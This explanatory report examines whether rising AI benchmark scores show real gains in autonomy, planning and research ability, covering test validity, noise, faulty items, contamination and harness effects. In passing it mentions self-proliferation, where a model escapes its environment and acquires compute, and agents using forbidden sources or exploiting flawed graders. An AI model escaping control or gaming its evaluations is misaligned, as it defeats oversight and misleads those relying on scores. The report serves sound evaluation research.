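# How far gains on AI benchmarks show progress in autonomy, planning and research ability

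## Benchmarks, capabilities and the question of what a gain shows

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Researchers build benchmarks to compare AI systems with one another and over time, and most public claims about progress in AI rest on them. Esposito and Zhang observe in *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) that when a company calls a new model state of the art, it almost always means that the model scored highest on some set of test items. Laboratories, governments and forecasters usually also want to know whether AI systems can work for long stretches without supervision, carry out plans in unfamiliar conditions, or do research, including research on AI itself. A higher score can be evidence on all of these, but the strength of that evidence depends on several steps between the test and the conclusion, any of which can fail.

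### The parts of a benchmark

In an invented but typical benchmark item, a tester gives a model the source code of a small calendar program and a user's complaint that appointments on 29 February show up on 1 March. The model has to find and fix the fault. It may read and edit files, run commands, and use up to two million tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. When it stops, an automatic checker runs twenty tests that the model has not seen, and the item counts as solved if all twenty pass.

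The task in this example is the complaint plus the code. The metric consists of a rule for scoring a single item (all twenty tests must pass) and a rule for combining the results, usually the share of items solved. The model is the trained system being tested. Its tools are the file editor and the command line, and its budget is two million tokens. Other benchmarks set the budget in hours, dollars or number of attempts.

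Changing any of these changes the result. If the tester accepts eighteen passes out of twenty, or lets the model try ten times and keeps the best attempt, the score rises even though the model has not changed. A larger token budget also raises the score, up to a point. According to Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026), experiments in letting models think for longer tend to show logarithmic gains at best, so going from one million tokens to ten million raises the score about as much as going from ten million to a hundred million.

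Benchmarks vary widely in what they demand. FrontierMath consists of 300 hard mathematics problems. In MirrorCode, the model writes large software packages from scratch in a highly structured setting. The Remote Labor Index uses real projects from freelancing platforms, and people grade the AI's work against a human's. Epoch AI places Andon Café, a real café that an AI agent owns and runs, at the far end of the range. It is closer to a case study than to a test with a fixed list of items.

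### Score, performance and capability

A score is the number a scoring rule produces. Performance is what a model did under stated conditions, including the tasks, tools and budget. Capability is what the model can do across the whole range of tasks and conditions that interest us. We cannot observe capability directly, so we have to infer it from performance, and we can overestimate or underestimate it.

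A test result can understate a model's capability when testers fail to draw out its best work. Drawing it out with prompts, tools and computing budget is called elicitation. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, keeps a public log of changes to its safety policy, and in the October 2024 entry it acknowledged that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques. These included best-of-N, in which the model produces several answers and the tester keeps the best, and chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model reasons in writing before it answers. Anthropic thought the risk of a substantial underestimate was low. Even so, a weakly elicited result shows only the minimum a model can do, with little indication of how much more it could do.

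A benchmark score can lead people to overestimate an ability when the task can be done without it. In *When high scores don't mean high intelligence*, Bean, Hafner and colleagues compare relying on such scores to racing someone at sudoku to find out who is smarter. Social scientists use the term "construct validity" for how well a test measures what it is meant to measure.

Esposito and Zhang put both kinds of trouble into one equation. For a model *i*,

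s_i = q_i + ξ_i + ε_i / B

where *s* is the score, *q* the model's true quality, ξ (xi) a systematic bias, ε (epsilon) random noise, and *B* the validity of the benchmark. Bias covers anything that predictably pushes the score away from the quality, such as test items that leaked into the training data. A higher *B* shrinks the noise and leaves the bias where it was.

The equation becomes more useful for present purposes when we subtract one model from another on the same benchmark:

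s₂ − s₁ = (q₂ − q₁) + (ξ₂ − ξ₁) + (ε₂ − ε₁) / B

A gain is the difference between two models' scores, so any bias that affects both scores equally cancels out. If leaked test items raised both scores by ten points, the gain is unaffected. But if the bias changed between the models, that change is counted as part of the gain. Successive models differ in their training data, their tools and how hard the developer worked on that particular test, which are all sources of bias.

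This model puts quality and score on the same scale, a questionable simplification because most benchmarks have no such scale. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* (Lizka, 2026) describes the typical benchmark as a grab-bag of tasks with a rule for adding up the results. As Lizka grants, an AI model that solves half of FrontierMath is probably better at mathematics than one that solves a third, but the scores do not show how much better.

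### Autonomy, planning and research ability

A capability is strategically relevant when its growth changes risk, power or the pace of AI development. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) listed nine dangerous capabilities, including cyber-offense, deception and weapons acquisition. They left out abilities that are useful for nearly everything, such as browsing the internet or understanding text, but acknowledged that these could also matter. They expected the worst scenarios to combine several of the nine. This report covers autonomy, planning and research ability, which play a part in many such scenarios.

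Autonomy is the ability to complete a task without human help, which includes deciding what to do next, noticing and fixing one's own mistakes, and obtaining whatever the task requires. It is separate from permission, since an operator can tightly restrict what a very autonomous model is allowed to do. The extreme case in Shevlane and colleagues' list is self-proliferation, where a model breaks out of the environment it runs in, earns money, uses it to buy computing power and operates a large number of other AI systems.

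Planning is the ability to form a sequence of interdependent steps towards a distant goal and to revise it sensibly when something gets in the way. Shevlane and colleagues add two conditions: the ability must carry over to novel settings, and it must not rely heavily on trial and error. Under the second condition, a model that solved the calendar item above by trying one patch after another until the program worked would have shown persistence and some coding skill but hardly any planning.

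Research ability is the ability to choose questions worth asking, devise ways of answering them, interpret the results and produce findings that others can build on. Research on AI worries people most because it produces better AI, which may then do more of the research. Shevlane and colleagues' entry on AI research covers abilities ranging from building new AI systems from scratch to significantly raising the productivity of the people a model assists. A month-long research project requires autonomy, planning and research ability, but a model can have some of these abilities without the others. For example, it might run a well-specified experiment alone for a week but be unable to choose the next one.

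### Decisions that depend on these abilities

Under its *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently minimized the associated risks. A model that reaches a "Critical" threshold needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that the framework remains the foundation of its approach. For AI self-improvement, one of the tracked categories, the Critical level includes a fivefold acceleration of progress from one model generation to the next, sustained for several months. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* (2026) argues that nobody can measure this acceleration because OpenAI never defined a "generational improvement". It proposes a halt once the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half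 the time, passes two months. This threshold is numerical, but by August 2026 Epoch AI was describing the best-known measurement of time horizons as saturated.

Anthropic set its own threshold for AI research at a doubling, and clarified in version 3.1 of its policy, in April 2026, that this meant doubling the rate of progress in aggregate AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. If AI helps researchers write code and analyze results twice as fast but their experiments still wait for the same chips, their productivity in the narrow sense has doubled, while progress may have sped up only a little. Anthropic has since changed the wording again. Version 3.4 of the policy took effect in July, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists an updated threshold.

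Deciding whether a model has reached such a threshold takes judgment. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold then in force, but added that ruling this out confidently was becoming harder and took more subjective judgment than it liked. On 10 November it stated in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compares this with the safety documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, in which Anthropic judged, with stated uncertainty, that this model had not met the threshold. Zinner argues that both can be true, since one document concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. This is a reasonable reading, and it means that the statement in the filing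 depended on a forecast, because tests of the current model were not enough to support it. On 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026).

The companies' frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the policy research organization RAND, suggests concrete triggers for public planners to revise assumptions that advanced AI is far off, including AI systems autonomously completing software projects of several weeks and substantially automating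 more than half of AI research.

### Where the question comes from

In a 2017 talk, Allan Dafoe, a scholar of AI governance, referred to superhuman AI in "strategically relevant domains". In *AI Governance*, a research agenda for the field, Dafoe (2018) called for "strategically relevant measures of performance" that would track or predict transformative capabilities, meaning those that could radically change welfare, wealth or power. This covers half of the question, in close to its present wording. He does not include the other half, how much additional capability each further gain brings, among the questions in his section on assessing progress. He proposed there to model how far performance improves with more training time, data or computing power.

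An appendix to the agenda sets a standard that still serves. Let *E* be an important event and *Y* the reaching of some target that is supposed to indicate it. Dafoe wanted

P(not Y | not E) ≈ 1 and P(Y | E) ≈ 1

Suppose *E* is "AI systems can do AI research unaided" and *Y* is "a model scores above 90% on a test of AI research tasks". The first condition rules out false alarms, where a model passes the test long before it can do the research. The second rules out misses, where models can do the research but still don't score above 90%, perhaps because some test items are faulty. Dafoe noted that an indicator can also fail through gaming, since people may find a way to reach the target that has little to do with the event.

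In the scheme that Shevlane and colleagues proposed in 2023, evaluation results feed a risk assessment, which then informs or binds decisions about training, deployment and security. Developers would also test weaker models first to forecast what a planned model will do. The scheme was meant to establish whether a given model is dangerous. As benchmark scores accumulated, the separate question of what an improvement of a given size implies became more prominent. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined many benchmarks into a capability index, a single scale for comparing models. By August 2026, Epoch AI was asking why scores in different domains rise together and whether a point on its own index might translate into something like revenue.

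### From a gain to a conclusion

Suppose a new model solves 75% of the problems in a software-repair benchmark, where the problems are like the calendar fault and the previous model solved 60%. A news report concludes that AI will soon speed up AI research. The higher score supports that conclusion only if six things are true.

1. The test is valid. Solving the items takes skill at repairing software, and there is no easier way through.
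2. The gain is real. The fifteen points do not come from leaked items, a bigger token budget or luck.
3. We know its size. The newly solved items might be barely harder than the old ones or very much harder, and the percentage looks the same in both cases.
4. We know its generality. The model may have improved at many kinds of work or only at repairing small programs.
5. The gain carries over to the target capability. Fixing a fault that somebody else has described is some distance from deciding what to investigate.
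6. The capability has an effect. Sarma and colleagues separate capability from deployment, and deployment from social change. In a survey of AI researchers that they cite, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, and for the full automation of labor it was 2116.

Moderate doubt about each link adds up over a chain like this. If we treat the links as yes-or-no questions and give each a 90% chance of holding when the earlier ones hold, the probability that all six hold is 0.9⁶, or about 53%. A broken link makes this gain poor evidence for the capability, but does not show that the capability is missing. Other evidence can also support a later link directly, without relying on the earlier ones. For example, a company that can measure its own research speeding up does not need to settle whether a software-repair test is valid.

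The chain concerns a single gain, but forecasts usually depend on what further gains will bring. Returns are constant if each further unit of gain on the measured axis adds the same amount to the target capability or effect, diminishing if each unit adds less than the one before, and increasing if each adds more. This pattern can change as gains accumulate. In a footnote to his agenda, Dafoe writes progress as min(X, Y, Z), the smallest of three inputs. If Y and Z are both 1, raising X from 0 to 1 brings constant returns, and raising it further adds nothing until Y and Z rise too.

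## Assessing whether a benchmark measures what it claims to measure

The first thing to check about a gain is whether the test is valid. Psychologists had to check validity long before AI benchmarks existed, because they wanted to measure traits, such as anxiety, that nobody can observe directly. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) is the classic account of how to justify such a measurement. It calls the trait that a tester assumes the scores reflect a "construct", and one of its examples is the "ability to plan experiments".

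In a hypothetical example from Cronbach and Meehl, scores on a test X correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. (Correlations run from −1 to 1, and 0 means no relation.) That is enough for someone who only wants to predict sweating, but anyone who claims that X measures proneness to anxiety must also address rival explanations, such as that X measures academic ambition. Further studies show that X correlates at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and at 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career aims, which makes anxiety a plausible explanation and ambition an unlikely one.

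Validity is a property of how scores are interpreted, so a benchmark can be valid for one claim and invalid for another. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) follows the psychologist Samuel Messick in treating construct validity as the overarching concept, supported by several kinds of evidence together. An assessor states the claim, defines the construct (what the test is meant to measure), and then examines the test's content and internal structure, whether its scores correlate with those on related tests but not unrelated ones, and whether they predict something outside the test. PaperBench, which OpenAI documented in detail, shows how far this procedure gets with a test of research ability.

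### The claim and the construct

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI agents can reproduce the experimental results of 20 machine-learning papers without using the original authors' code. For each paper, the agent submits its own code and a script that runs all of it. The testers run the script on a fresh machine, and an AI judge grades the outcome against a long list of criteria. *PaperBench* proposes the benchmark as a measure of model autonomy for OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and of machine-learning R&D for Google DeepMind's equivalent. It also suggests that a model with a high score would be able to do a meaningful amount of open-ended machine-learning research.

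These claims differ a lot in strength. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?*, sort the claims that an evaluation can support into five levels:

1. The output looks plausible.
2. It is correct under defined checks.
3. The process behind it was competent.
4. The results hold up against human performance or users' judgments.
5. The work advances science.

In this classification, most of the research benchmarks support claims at level 2, and level 5 is listed as a direction for future work. The claim that an agent can replicate machine-learning papers is about correctness, which PaperBench tests almost directly, but the claim that it can do open-ended research needs much more support.

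Starace and colleagues define replication as understanding the paper, writing code for all its experiments, running them and fixing what goes wrong. They give no comparable definition of research ability, which also includes choosing questions and devising ways to answer them. In PaperBench, the agent gets the question, the design and the expected result from the paper and has to produce the implementation. We cannot assume that the untested skills improve along with the tested ones. On MLRC-Bench, where agents propose new methods and implement them, Zhang and colleagues report a correlation of −0.06 between how novel a method was rated and how well it worked.

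PaperBench is a better measure of autonomy, since the agents worked for up to 12 hours without help. But the testers gave them a machine and access to the online services they needed, and Starace and colleagues state that they did not intend to test whether an agent can obtain online accounts. A model could score well on PaperBench and still be unable to obtain these resources itself.

### Content

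Cronbach and Meehl would collect evidence on content by defining a universe of possible items and sampling from it systematically. Starace and colleagues built PaperBench from 20 papers on 12 topics, all of which ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, had selected for prominent presentation in 2024. They spent weeks on each paper, writing the grading criteria with one of its authors. This is good evidence that PaperBench covers the replication of strong recent papers. It is weaker evidence that the benchmark covers research inside an AI company, because all 20 projects had already succeeded and the agents had only one A10 graphics processor for experiments.

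The benchmark has 8,316 criteria spread over 20 papers, and the criteria for one paper tend to be met or missed together. A submission that lacks the required script, for example, scores zero on every criterion about running the code or matching the results. Starace and colleagues offer the number of criteria as a partial answer to the worry that 20 papers are too few, but for judging how well a score would carry over to other papers, the sample size is closer to 20 than to 8,316.

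An assessor should also check whether a model can earn the score without the ability. DiscoveryBench tests whether agents can find hypotheses in datasets, but Zhang and colleagues report that Llama-3 scored 12.1 when it could analyze the data and 11.5 when it had no data. Nearly all of its score must have come from hints in the question and the dataset description. PaperBench limits such shortcuts by hiding the grading criteria from agents, and Starace and colleagues gave a score of zero to the 10 runs out of 646 that used forbidden sources. They warn that future models may have learned the original papers' code in training.

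### Internal structure and scoring

If a benchmark measures a single ability, models that do well on one part of it should tend to do well on the others. PaperBench has three kinds of criteria: whether the code looks correct, whether it ran, and whether the results match the paper's. Starace and colleagues also released a cheaper version that grades only the code. OpenAI's model o1 scored 43.4% on the code-only version and 24.4% on the full benchmark. Its results on the two had a correlation of 0.48, which means they share about 23% of their variation (the correlation squared). So code that looks right is a poor guide to whether the experiment will work. However, the correlation comes from one model, and the paper's main text has no analysis of whether the three kinds of criteria would rank a larger set of models differently.

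The scoring method also needs evidence that it is accurate. Human experts took tens of hours to grade a single attempt, so Starace and colleagues used a model, o3-mini, as the judge. On criteria that people had also graded, the judge was right 83% of the time, compared with 48% for random guessing. Random mistakes largely cancel out over hundreds of criteria, but a consistent mistake, such as giving too much credit to well-documented code, would make a model trained to write good documentation appear to gain in research ability. Starace and colleagues call for tests with submissions designed to fool the judge.

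### Agreement with related tests and separation from others

Psychologists call agreement between tests of the same construct convergent evidence, and separation between tests of different constructs discriminant evidence. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) proposed measuring several traits with each of several methods and examining both kinds of evidence in one table. If researchers test fifty models on planning and on factual knowledge, using a multiple-choice test and a long practical task for each, the two planning tests should agree more than the two multiple-choice tests do. If the multiple-choice tests agree more, the scores depend on the format more than on the ability being tested.

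In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) adapted this method to 56 benchmarks and 53 models. Model rankings on reasoning benchmarks matched rankings on knowledge benchmarks about as closely as they matched one another. They also tried to predict individual answers, measuring accuracy on a scale from 0.5 (guessing) to 1. Assuming two separate abilities instead of one shared ability improved accuracy by 0.011 for pairs of one reasoning and one knowledge benchmark, and by 0.016 for pairs of two reasoning benchmarks. If reasoning and knowledge were distinct, the mixed pairs should have improved more. In a subset of benchmarks with varied formats, sharing a format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as sharing a concept.

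The method can also show that a particular benchmark measures something other than what its label says. BBQ, a test of social bias, includes items like this: Maria and John often go to the gym together, so who is strong? The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model may answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly, and Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy correlates more strongly with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks. They did not remove the effect of general ability, which may make scores on all capability benchmarks correlate. They also used only single-turn tasks, so their results give no direct evidence about long agentic tests such as PaperBench.

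In PaperBench, which tests how well models replicate research, which of two models scored higher depended on the agent program used to run them. Starace and colleagues first used a simple program that let the model stop at any point. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 21.0% and o1 scored 13.2%. They then used a program that kept the model working for the full time and told it to proceed piece by piece. Claude's score fell to 16.1%, while o1's rose to 24.4%.

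There is little evidence that PaperBench agrees with related tests. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (2026) reports results for one research agent on both PaperBench and a set of machine-learning competitions, but researchers need scores from many models to see whether two benchmarks rank them alike. Starace and colleagues tested six models in their main experiment. With only six, unrelated scores would show a correlation stronger than 0.8, positive or negative, about one time in twenty. They estimated that it cost $400 to run o1 on one paper and $66 to grade the attempt, so at those prices a single run of all 20 papers on 53 models would cost about half a million dollars. Scores from that many models would let researchers check whether PaperBench correlates more closely with ordinary coding benchmarks than with other tests of research.

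### Prediction of an outside criterion

The remaining kind of evidence compares the score with a criterion, something people care about for its own sake. Cronbach and Meehl call this concurrent validity when the tester measures both at about the same time, and predictive validity when the criterion is measured later. For PaperBench, a good criterion would be how much useful research a laboratory gets out of each model. The main text of the PaperBench paper reports no such comparison. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which describes how the company's most capable systems drive its own research, suggests one possible source for such a criterion.

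Starace and colleagues compared o1 with eight current or former PhD students in machine learning. On three papers, the best of three human attempts reached 41.4% after 48 hours, and o1 reached 26.6%. Cronbach and Meehl recommend checking a test by comparing groups that ought to differ. It would have looked suspicious if o1, a model from 2024, had outscored trained researchers, so this result counts slightly in PaperBench's favor. It would count for more if the scores had also tracked differences in research skill among people, for example if experienced scientists had outscored new students. The participants could also use AI assistants, so their score was not purely human.

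Agreement with other benchmarks cannot replace evidence of this kind. When OpenAI released another research benchmark, FrontierScience, Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI, told TIME that he expected it to correlate highly with existing tests but not to be very informative about when models will be useful in research. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) reports that structural and predictive tests of validity also give conflicting results for economic benchmarks. PaperBench is a well-made test of replicating machine-learning papers, but a gain on it supports a claim about autonomous research only in combination with other evidence.

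### A review of 445 benchmarks

Few benchmarks come with as much documentation as PaperBench. Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 in the proceedings of six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189. A language model, which they had checked against human decisions on 50 articles, then screened these and left 522. A team of 29 experts read those, kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one, and answered 21 questions about each. Two people coded a random 46 of the articles, and their agreement was moderate, averaging 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Small differences between the percentages they report therefore mean little.

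Just over half of the articles (53.4%) gave any evidence that the benchmark was valid, even counting arguments that its tasks were realistic. About a third (35.2%) compared the benchmark with others of its kind, and 32.4% compared it with human performance. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so readers of most of the articles cannot tell whether one model's lead over another is due to chance. Most articles (78.2%) defined what the benchmark was meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. The review left out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, including some of the most influential ones.

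Bean and colleagues made eight recommendations to benchmark designers, which also work as a checklist for readers:

1. Define the ability, say what the definition leaves out, and measure its parts separately.
2. Measure only that ability. Check whether models fail because of the answer format or some unrelated skill.
3. Choose items that represent the whole range of tasks, and vary their wording.
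4. If the items come from an older dataset, report its weaknesses and compare results on the two.
5. Test for items that leaked into training data, and keep some items private.
6. Justify the sample size and report the uncertainty of every main score.
7. Study the errors to see whether they reflect a lack of the target ability.
8. Defend each step from the definition to the task, the metric and the final claim.

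They applied the list to GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. They judged it generally valid as a measure of grade-school mathematics, though leaked questions had probably inflated later scores. But they thought the step from "math problems" to "logical reasoning" needed a clearer argument. A similar argument is needed to treat replicating a paper as evidence of the ability to do research.

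### Whether an evaluation needs a theory of capability

Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that this kind of checking should begin with an explicit theory of what it means to be capable. Most evaluations already rely on one without saying so. When testers report the percentage of items solved, they are in effect using classical test theory, which holds that

φ = θ + ε

where φ (phi) is the observed score, θ (theta) the true ability and ε random error. The error must average zero and be unrelated to the ability. Item response theory makes a different assumption. The probability of solving item *i* is

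P(correct on *i*) = σ(aᵢθ − bᵢ)

where *b* is the item's difficulty, *a* is how strongly success depends on ability, and σ (sigma) is a function that turns any number into a probability. On this theory, a model that solves half of a hard test has more ability than one that solves half of an easy test. Cognitive diagnostic models replace the single ability with a list of skills, and some of them assume that an item requires every skill on its list.

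The choice of theory can change the conclusions. Jo and Wilson analyzed seven open models on eight tasks under four theories. Several models did badly at recommending movies, which the researchers had linked to social reasoning. Under a theory that included no other skill that could explain the failures, the models were rated weak at social reasoning. When Jo and Wilson added world knowledge as a skill, it accounted for much of the poor performance, and the estimates of social reasoning rose markedly even though the models' answers were the same. PaperBench raises a similar question. The model o3-mini scored 2.6% with the simple agent program, and Starace and colleagues saw in its logs that it often struggled to use its tools. If replication requires coding, planning and tool use together, we can learn very little about the model's planning from that score.

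All these theories come from testing people, and Jo and Wilson themselves raise the objection that models break their assumptions. A person's slips may be roughly random, but a model's answers can shift systematically with the wording of a question, the settings it runs under or the earlier conversation. They write this as

φᵢ = θᵢ + s(xᵢ) + r(h) + g(c) + εᵢ

where *s*, *r* and *g* are the effects of wording, settings and context. Adding more items does not remove these effects if the same team wrote all of them in the same style. Professional exams have a related weakness. As Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, report, critics object that bar exams overemphasize what language models are good at and bear little resemblance to a lawyer's daily work. This is a strong objection to copying human tests unchanged. It does not favor doing without a theory, because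 a plain percentage also assumes that the errors cancel out. Testers can reduce the problem by putting each question in several wordings and treating the variation as part of the result.

Another reply is that if a score reliably predicts what models do in the world, nobody needs to know what ability lies behind it. Cronbach and Meehl accept this for some purposes. An employer does not care whether a worker can manipulate blocks, as long as the block test predicts something the employer does care about. Similarly, a company choosing a model for routine programming can check its benchmark against the work it gets from the model.

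The justification weakens when conditions change. Eriksson and colleagues describe a model that seemed to detect collapsed lungs in X-ray images with high accuracy. Most of the positive images showed a chest drain, which doctors insert to treat the condition, and the model had learned to recognize the drain. Its performance dropped by over 20% when researchers removed those images. The original score would have predicted how well the model did on similar archives, but not on untreated patients, whom doctors most need to find. Cronbach and Meehl argued that forecasts about new situations generally depend on constructs, because no one has yet measured the correlation there. AI models often face new situations as training methods change and people use them for new kinds of work.

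Testing whether a benchmark predicts an outcome also requires cases of that outcome. Dafoe wanted indicators that almost never miss the event they are meant to signal. Until AI systems do AI research unaided, nobody can estimate from cases how often a benchmark would miss that event, so a benchmark meant to signal it has to rely on an argument about which abilities such research requires. Jo and Wilson treat theory and prediction as complementary, with performance in the world as the final test.

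## Checking that a higher score is a real improvement

A score on a valid test can rise without the model becoming more capable. Luck can account for a few points, and faulty items, leaked solutions, a more generous set-up or a trick that exploits flaws in the scoring can account for many more. The best-documented recent cases come from coding and puzzle benchmarks. In SWE-bench, a model receives a bug report or change request from a real open-source project and writes a patch, which hidden tests grade. In August 2024 OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a selection of 500 items that software engineers had checked, and it became the standard measure of progress in AI coding.

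### Sampling noise

Suppose an old model solves 400 of 500 items (80%) and a new one solves 420 (84%). If we treat the items as a random sample from a larger pool, the standard error of each score (the typical size of the chance error) is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the score and n is the number of items. That gives 1.79 percentage points for the old model and 1.64 for the new one. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of their squares, or 2.43 points, and the 95% margin is 1.96 times that, or about 4.8 points. The true gain could plausibly be anything from −0.8 to 8.8 points, so we can't be sure that the new model is better.

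This calculation ignores the fact that both models attempted the same items. A paired comparison uses that fact by looking only at the items on which they differ. If the new model solves 30 items that the old one failed, and fails 10 that the old one solved, then

z = (30 − 10) / √(30 + 10) ≈ 3.2

If the models were equally good, each of those 40 items would be a coin toss, and a split this uneven would come up about once in 500 tries, so the gain is clear. But the same two scores could also come from 84 items fixed and 64 broken, as we would expect if the two models' successes were independent. Then z is only 1.6. Readers cannot tell these cases apart from the two percentages alone, which is a good reason for testers to publish results item by item.

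Some of the noise comes from the choice of items and some from the model, which may solve an item on one run and fail it on the next. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) finds that the noise from the model is typically larger in paired comparisons, so averaging several runs reduces the noise a lot. In June 2026, LayerLens ran Qwen3.7 Max twice on SWE-bench Verified with the same agent program and got 70.6% and 72.8%, a difference of 11 items (*What a benchmark score actually measures*).

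Repeated runs do not make up for a small set of items. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) ran seven models five times each on 100 difficult programming tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, but the gap was not statistically significant. Pigott also chose tasks that were hard for current models. This is a reasonable way to keep a test useful, but some failures during selection are bad luck, so it tends to make those models look slightly worse than they are. A later model that was not used in the selection could then score higher without being better.

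Published error bars may be too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. If the standard error in the paired example above were too small by that much, z would fall from 3.2 to between 1.3 and 1.9, and the gain would be uncertain again.

### Faulty items

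OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes an audit of the 138 items that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each item, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the items. One item asks for better handling of type hints in Python, but its tests reject any solution without a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions. Another describes one bug, but its tests check for three because the original programmers had fixed all three together.

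About 82 items, or 16% of the benchmark, are faulty. Faulty items that every model fails don't affect the gain from one model to another. The gain becomes misleading when a newer model starts to pass items that a skilled engineer would fail without inside knowledge.

OpenAI recommended a harder successor, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated review judged 200 of the 731 public tasks to be broken, and human engineers counted 249. A separate audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found that 15 to 24% of tasks were unsolvable. Meanwhile, the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A score of 80.3% means about 587 solved tasks, but by OpenAI's counts only 482 to 531 tasks are sound, so the best model must have passed at least 56 broken ones.

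Broken tasks alone cannot explain the gain. In the worst case, the new model passed all 249 of them and the old model passed none. The new model would then have solved 338 of the 482 sound tasks and the old one 170, a gain of 35 percentage points. Leaked solutions could reduce this further.

Benchmark faults matter more when comparing models with similar scores. Stanford HAI's *Squashing Fantastic Bugs* reports that DeepSeek-R1 moved from third-lowest to second place when researchers corrected a benchmark. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, cites a project that added stronger tests to two versions of SWE-bench and found that rankings changed in roughly 25 to 41% of cases.

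Benchmark designers can catch many faults before release. Pigott checked that every reference solution got full marks and the unmodified code got zero. Nearly half the tasks also come with alternative, lazy and deliberately deceptive patches, which the grader must classify correctly.

### Contamination

Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies, in a model's training data. SWE-bench is especially exposed to it because the bug reports and their fixes are public. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each item in SWE-bench Verified for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the description for some items. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one item when given only the item's ID.

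Such recall proves exposure but does not show how much that exposure raised the score. Success on items that nobody could be expected to solve from the description is a better clue. GPT-5.2 solved 31 items that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled roughly which version of the software had introduced that parameter.

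Those 31 items are worth 6.2 points. Over the preceding six months, the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen 6.0 points, from 74.9% to 80.9%. Contamination could therefore explain the entire gain, although earlier models may have solved many of the same items, in which case it would explain less. OpenAI concluded that higher scores on the benchmark no longer reflect meaningful improvement in software development, and stopped reporting them. The 31 items alone don't support a claim that strong, but they are a good reason not to treat a gain of a few points as evidence of improvement.

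Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, points out that OpenAI has not published its verdicts on individual tasks from either audit, so nobody else can recalculate scores on only the sound tasks. Developers still report results, but with warnings. In the release notes for Claude Opus 4.7, for example, Anthropic disclosed that its checks for memorization had flagged some SWE-bench problems. Ganhotra wants every leaderboard to publish its audit results and a second score on any cleaner subset.

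Ganhotra also cites a 2024 study of two older coding benchmarks, in which models did 32 to 62.5% better on the items most similar to their training data than on the least similar ones. Some of that difference may come from easier problems rather than memorization, since common kinds of problem tend to be easier as well as more frequent in the data. Private items avoid this problem. Pigott released 24 of his 100 tasks and held back the other 76, so if a future model does far better on the public ones, there will be reason to suspect that they were in its training data.

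### Changes in elicitation and computing

The puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3 shows how much the test set-up can affect a score. It consists of unfamiliar games without instructions, so the player must work out the rules and the goal. The score compares the number of actions a model needs with a human baseline, and 100% means finishing every level at least as efficiently as that baseline. The foundation ARC Prize runs the tests with a harness, a program that connects the model to the game.

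In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to the harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages when the history grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized the old history, the same model scored 38.3% and produced a sixth as much text. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues used a harness that makes a model write the rules of each game as a program, test the program against what happens, and plan with it. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 reached 99% this way with no change to the models. However, any game that scored below 80 was played again with the stronger model and the better result was kept, which raises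 the score by itself.

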